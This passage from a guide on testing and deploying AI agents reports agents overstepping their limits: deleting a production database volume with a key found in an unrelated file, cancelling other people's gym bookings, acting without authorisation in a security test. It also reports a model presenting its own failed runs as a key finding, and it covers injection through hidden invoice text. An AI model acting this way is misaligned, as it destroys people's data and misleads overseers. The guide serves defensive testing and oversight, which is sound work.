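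The other side can cite a post by antjanlaban, a Railway customer, that mentions no agent. A person apparently made the same API call as the agent at PocketOS and got the same result. Another Railway customer wrote in the forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* that anyone who doesn't leave a production key in a random file "should be fine".

Madden goes further and calls such losses "tool failures". He argues that for decades the makers of database tools have expected users to know what they are doing and blamed them for any data they lose. Older versions of Prisma suggested a complete reset when they couldn't handle the state of a database, and both people and agents went along with it. Madden leads the team that builds Prisma and was promoting its next version, but his argument is more credible because he is criticising his own company's earlier product.

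Anthropic's tests also give this side some support. In more than a hundred coding scenarios, some of which involved deleting data volumes, Opus 4.6 was more careful than its predecessor about checking first and warning of data loss. Another Claude model graded the results. If a comparatively cautious model can still delete a company's database, waiting for a better model is a poor way to prevent such deletions.

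The gym case divides people in the same way. The Next Web reports the security researcher Florian Roth's argument that Andrew asked to move to the top of the list when there was no legitimate way to do so. It objects that, according to ABC News, the first cancellation came before Andrew had asked for anything. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) puts his request first. The order matters for judging Andrew, though he didn't ask the assistant to remove anybody in either version. The security expert Bruce Schneier draws a lesson for the software's makers in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026), predicting that AI will find and exploit any vulnerability that exists.

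A model also took unauthorised actions against a real software project during a July 2026 security test by the UK AI Security Institute. The test ran with cyber safeguards off, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Antjanlaban meant to delete a volume and picked the wrong one, whereas the agent at PocketOS had no instruction to delete anything and used a key it had found in an unrelated file. An employee with a credential problem in a test system would more likely have asked a colleague. The model's behaviour therefore explains why the agent tried to delete the volume that Friday, while the access failures explain why the attempt worked and why nobody could reverse it straight away.

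An agent also gets many more chances to go wrong than a careless employee. Suppose, for illustration, that the invoice agent makes 1,200 tool calls a day and tries an unintended route once in every 100,000 calls. It would do so three times in a working year of 250 days. A company can't do much about that rate beyond choosing its model and wording its instructions well, but it has far more control over what the agent can reach when it tries.

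Legal responsibility is less clear. Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer quoted by The Next Web, points out that software can't be liable because it isn't a legal person. Those who could be liable in the gym case include the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the booking system. Delaney says liability under Australian law would depend on what the user had authorised and which risks people could reasonably have foreseen. After the PocketOS, gym and shadow database cases, a company will find it harder to argue that it couldn't have foreseen an agent using access nobody meant to give it.

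## Testing whether the limits hold

The surest way to find gaps in a limit is to attempt the forbidden action before the agent handles real invoices. Somebody at PocketOS could have discovered what the domain key permitted by trying to delete an empty test volume with it. A settings page shows what a limit is supposed to do, but some limits do less than they appear to. For example, an Exchange filter leaves an older company-wide grant in force, and PostgreSQL's row rules don't apply to a privileged service key.

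### A test in six steps

The first step uses the real systems, because a copy may have different permissions. The later steps can run on a copy of the mailbox, the portal form and the ledger. The figures are illustrative, like the invoice agent's 120 invoices a day.

| Step | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| 1. Attempt each forbidden action with the agent's real credentials and no model | The service refuses every attempt, and a matching permitted action succeeds |
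| 2. Run ordinary invoices | No wrong entry in 7,200 invoices, and at most 2% sent to a clerk needlessly |
| 3. Run faulty and hostile invoices | No wrong entry reaches the ledger, and no change of bank details skips the approver |
| 4. Revoke access after the fifth of an invoice's ten tool calls | The ledger refuses the agent within five minutes, and a script lists the half-finished invoice |
| 5. Restore damaged entries from backup | The entries match the originals, and the clerks' later work survives |
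| 6. Reconstruct one action from the logs alone | An outsider identifies the source email, the rule and the approver within 30 minutes |

In step 1, a tester signs in as the agent from an ordinary script. The attempts must do no harm if a limit turns out to be missing. In PostgreSQL, the tester can add a condition that no row meets:

```sql
-- Connected as invoice_agent; run each command separately
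UPDATE suppliers SET account_no = 'test' WHERE false;
DELETE FROM ledger WHERE false;
INSERT INTO proposed_entries (approved) SELECT true WHERE false;
```

PostgreSQL checks permissions even if no row matches, so each command should fail with "permission denied". If one succeeds, it matches no rows and so changes nothing. Salary rows need a different test, because a row rule hides rows instead of returning an error. The agent's query should return no salary rows, and an administrator's query should confirm that some exist.

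Testing a matching permitted action as well guards against a false pass. If the agent's access token has expired, the service will refuse every request, so the limits will appear to work even if they don't.

For step 2, the company can replay old invoices that clerks have already entered. Ordinary code compares the agent's values with the clerks', and a person reviews only the differences, since sometimes the clerk was wrong. Step 3 adds blurred scans, duplicates, a portal that times out halfway, and hidden text with a new account number. The testers should also replace the model with a script that outputs the worst calls it can. This shows what a hijacked agent could do without anyone having to find a working attack.

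The checks themselves need testing. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), which tests agents in simulated offices, required a correct reference run to pass every check and about seven deliberately wrong runs for each task to fail. When five models graded runs without these written checks, four missed more than half of the failed runs. A company therefore shouldn't ask a model whether the agent "did well".

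In step 4, the tester leaves the harness running, because stopping it would hide that the ledger still accepts the old access token. In step 5, someone alters 15 entries, an hour's work for the agent, and a clerk adds some new ones before the repair begins. After the repair, the harness's list of processed messages must also match the ledger.

The investigator in step 6 is not allowed to question the agent or its developers. She should reconstruct a refused call as well as a completed one. Surapani and colleagues trace a refused call from the user's instruction to the audit record and show how the outcome depends on where the software makes the check.

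### Permissions and models need different tests

A permission is a fixed rule, so one refused call can confirm that the agent's role cannot update the supplier table that way, unless somebody later changes the role. Covering every route is harder. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion that was permanent through the API, so testing only the dashboard would have been misleading. Thresholds need a test on each side, such as €5,000.00 and €5,000.01.

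A model can enter 300 invoices correctly and misread the next. Suppose it fails on each invoice with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would still occur 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the source of the rule of thumb used earlier for approvals.

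| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this still allows at 120 invoices a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1.2 a day |
| 1,200 | 0.25% | 0.3 a day |
| 7,200 | 0.04% | 1 in 20 working days |

The agent handles 2,400 invoices in 20 working days. To rule out a rate above one failure in 2,400, the company needs about 7,200 trials with no failures, or about 11,400 if the test plan allows one failure. An agent that fails once in 2,400 invoices on average would still fail at least twice in about a quarter of all 20-day periods.

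The trials also have to be independent, so running 72 invoices 100 times each doesn't count as 7,200 trials. If the agent always misreads one supplier's layout and none of the 72 invoices come from that supplier, repeating them won't reveal the problem.

### Attackers who adapt

The arithmetic assumes that the test invoices are a random sample of those that will arrive later, but a fraudster's invoices aren't random. Suppose one wording in 10,000 gets the agent to request a false bank account. A test with 300 randomly chosen wordings would miss it 97 percent of the time, and the company would report a failure rate below 1 percent. The fraudster can keep trying until he finds that wording, then use it in every invoice he sends. The company's reported rate doesn't predict how often those invoices will succeed.

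A company can hire people to attack the agent and record how long they tried and what they achieved. This test is useful, but a stronger attacker may still succeed, as the injection tests on coding agents showed. The refusals in step 1 are better evidence that the limits will hold against an attacker, because the database's response doesn't depend on how anyone words an email.

### How reliable agents are at office work

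The research group Epoch AI tests models on work its own staff do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in the November round met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that six models in the October round received 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, data tools and research on data centres. Each model had about the same context as a new employee, its own workspace and a Google account. It got one attempt per task, with no human help.

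The leaders in October scored 65 percent, which Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, call a failed task because Epoch would reject or revise such work from an employee. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22 percent of runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. An invoice agent that made a similar mistake might report that a supplier had sent no bill when the agent had failed to open the attachment.

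Invoice entry is much better defined than most of Epoch's work. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that job. The invoice agent's work is probably more like making the chart than like the experiment.

One attempt per task can't show whether an agent would succeed again. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran each of 507 business tasks 20 times per model in a test environment called Thinkingbox. The tasks include refunds, booking changes and insurance claims. Every run starts from a fresh copy of the database. Code then checks the final records, and the run fails if any required change is missing or the agent has made an extra one. CoworkerBench repeats each of its 100 simulated workdays three times, with the agent handling mail, chat and a calendar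 among colleagues played by other models.

| Test | Model | Success in a single run | Success in every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinkingbox, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Thinkingbox, 20 runs | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Thinkingbox, 20 runs | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |
| CoworkerBench, 3 runs | GPT-6.2 Astra | 68.2% | 50.0% |

Opus 5 succeeded 20 times in a row on nearly half of the Thinkingbox tasks, but only a little over a third of the time on the rest. If all the tasks were equally hard for it, it would have succeeded 20 times in a row on about 3 tasks in 10,000. Its failures cluster in particular tasks, so a company testing such a model learns more by using varied invoices than by repeating the same ones. Qwen3.8-27B is more erratic, solving 89 percent of the tasks at least once but only 11 percent every time, so a good demonstration proves very little about its reliability.

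About 80 percent of the failures, averaged over 14 models, involved errors in using tools. The agent didn't recover from an error or an unsuccessful lookup, and sometimes it carried on as if the action had worked. In another 10 percent, the agent's writes went through but left the records wrong, though for Opus 5 the figure was 2 percent. Many failed runs ended cleanly after valid changes to the database, so the agent's message that it has finished is poor evidence of success. *EmailBench* (2026) reports the same problem in office mail, where the individual operations mostly worked but the best of eight configurations completed 33.5 percent of the tasks.

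The failures in CoworkerBench are closer to the kind that approval gates are meant to prevent. In one task, the agent acts as programming director of a TV station, and a network broadcast displaces an advertiser's show. The agent may not offer the advertiser a new slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra passed every check in one run and made the offer too early in the other two. In one of those two, it then tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already read it.

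Across all models, agents passed 92.8 percent of the checks that were hard for technical reasons, but only 61.3 percent of those that called for discretion and fairness. Fifty-four professionals did the same workdays, and the average agent beat them on everything except discretion, where it did no better. Having a model reason for longer cut failures to act by 30 percent but failures to hold back by only 10 percent, so longer reasoning is a weak substitute for an approval gate.

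These scores probably understate how agents do on routine work, because Barres and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed. The invoice agent has fewer decisions to make than a programming director, but neither benchmark predicts its error rate. In Thinkingbox, Opus 5 succeeded in 81 percent of retail runs but only 50 percent of booking runs, and this variation is another reason to test on the company's own invoices.

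### Measures to report together

An agent that sends every invoice to a clerk will complete no harmful actions, but it won't save anyone work either. A company should therefore look at six measures together, with limits like these for the invoice agent.

| Measure | Limit for launch (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions completed | None |
| Legitimate actions refused | 2% |
| Human time | 60 minutes a day |
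| Delay | One hour for nine in ten small invoices |
| Time to detect a fault | Two hours |
| Time to stop the agent | Five minutes |

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends setting the minimum acceptable results before the runs begin, which makes it harder to excuse a disappointing score afterwards. It also keeps the measures separate instead of combining them into one number. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test on customer databases, similarly separates the 165 tasks that include something the agent must not do from the 390 that don't. A single average could hide poor results on the smaller group.

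The company should also count how often the limits block the agent from taking a forbidden action. Blocked attempts do no harm, but if the number rises from one a month to ten a day, something has changed in the agent or in the mail it receives.

A manager can measure how long detection takes by planting a fault in the test copy at a time the reviewers don't know. The measured time replaces a guess in the earlier calculation of exposure, which assumed that somebody would notice and stop the agent within two hours and put the loss at €400,000. If people take three hours to notice and five minutes to stop it, the same rate limit allows 112 wrong entries, worth up to €560,000.

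### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the agent receives copies of the day's real mail and writes its proposed entries to a table that no program posts to the ledger. The clerks work as before, and each evening ordinary code compares their entries with the agent's. This tests the agent on current invoices, including those from new suppliers that are missing from the archive. There is no risk to the ledger because the agent holds no credential that can write to the real systems.

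Shadow running reveals less about what happens after a write. The agent never submits a form to the live portal, so it won't encounter the portal's error messages, which matter a good deal if tool errors cause most failures. At 120 invoices a day, collecting 7,200 trials would also take 60 working days. Testing on the archive is faster because the harness can run many old invoices at once. Shadow running can then show whether the current mail is harder than the archive.

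The company can then release the agent in stages, as the Five Eyes agencies advise.

| Stage | Entries the agent makes without approval | Condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | None | Ten working days within all the limits |
| Full approval | None | Ten working days, with the approvers catching the planted errors |
| Small amounts | Up to €500 | Twenty working days with no harmful action |
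| Normal operation | Up to €5,000 | |

The €500 stage reduces the maximum loss for 80 wrong entries from €400,000 to €40,000. If a harmful action gets through, the agent should go back a stage until somebody has found the cause.

Evidence accumulates slowly once people stop checking every entry, because an unchecked invoice doesn't count as a clean trial. At ten invoices a day, checking 7,200 would take 720 working days, or almost three years. The company therefore needs to collect most of its evidence before the third stage.

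### When the evidence no longer applies

All these results describe one version of the agent. After a change, the company has to repeat the tests that the change could affect.

| What changed | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| The model or its instructions | 2 and 3 |
| A tool, connector or permission | 1, 2 and 3 |
| The login service or the ledger software | 1, 4 and 5 |
| The harness | All six |

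A newer model isn't always better. In Li and colleagues' Thinkingbox tests, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58 percent of runs, compared with 65 percent for the older GPT-5.4. The fixed permissions don't depend on the model, but step 1 takes only minutes once it is scripted, so it makes sense to run it every night.

People forget to retest, especially when a vendor makes the change. A proposal from November 2026 would have software reduce the agent's permissions until new evidence is available. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, starts from a ceiling, which is the most the agent's owner would ever let it do. What the agent may do at a given moment depends on the evidence that still supports it. If *X<sub>t</sub>* is the state of the agent and its surroundings at time *t*, the usable evidence is

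*E<sub>t</sub>* = {*e* : *e* is valid at *t* and *e* applies to *X<sub>t</sub>*}.

A report may meet only one of the two conditions. For example, a report on 7,200 clean invoices may be genuine but describe last month's model. The software works out which claims the usable evidence supports, such as "the agent enters small invoices correctly", and a policy turns those claims into permissions. If the vendor replaces the model, the report no longer supports the claim, and small invoices need approval again. The permission returns after the new model passes the tests, but it never exceeds the ceiling.

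An agent's permissions can shrink even if the agent stays the same. Shajari's example is a trading agent whose tests assumed a calm market. When prices start to swing, those tests no longer justify letting it trade alone. For the invoice agent, the equivalent might be a new subsidiary whose suppliers write in a language the tests didn't include.

Some actions will already be waiting when the permissions change. Shajari numbers each version of the permissions and attaches the current number to every authorisation. Suppose the software authorises a trade under version 41, and the limit falls while the trade is still in the queue. The permissions are now at version 42, so the last checkpoint rejects the trade. The invoice agent's posting program could check entries in the staging table in the same way.

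So far Shajari has tested the design only in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker. The design rejected outdated orders and restored permissions as intended, which shows that it can work in one setting. Shajari doesn't claim that it prevents harmful behaviour in general.

The difficult part is listing what each piece of evidence depends on. If nobody records that the tests used sharp scans, switching to a cheaper scanner won't trigger a new evaluation. If the list includes the agent's memory, every new note could cast doubt on the evidence. Shajari's software changes the permissions only if a fresh evaluation gives a different result, but somebody still has to decide which notes matter. Automatically reducing permissions also gives the approvers more work, because they then have to check all 120 invoices a day.

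Most companies could build a simple version. The posting program stores the versions of the model, instructions and tools that passed the tests, and holds every entry for approval if the harness reports a different version. This fails if a vendor changes a model without changing its name, so the company can also replay 20 old invoices each morning. Even if the model reads all 20 correctly, its failure rate could still be about 14 percent, so the morning check can catch a model that has become much worse but not one that has started to misread one invoice a day.
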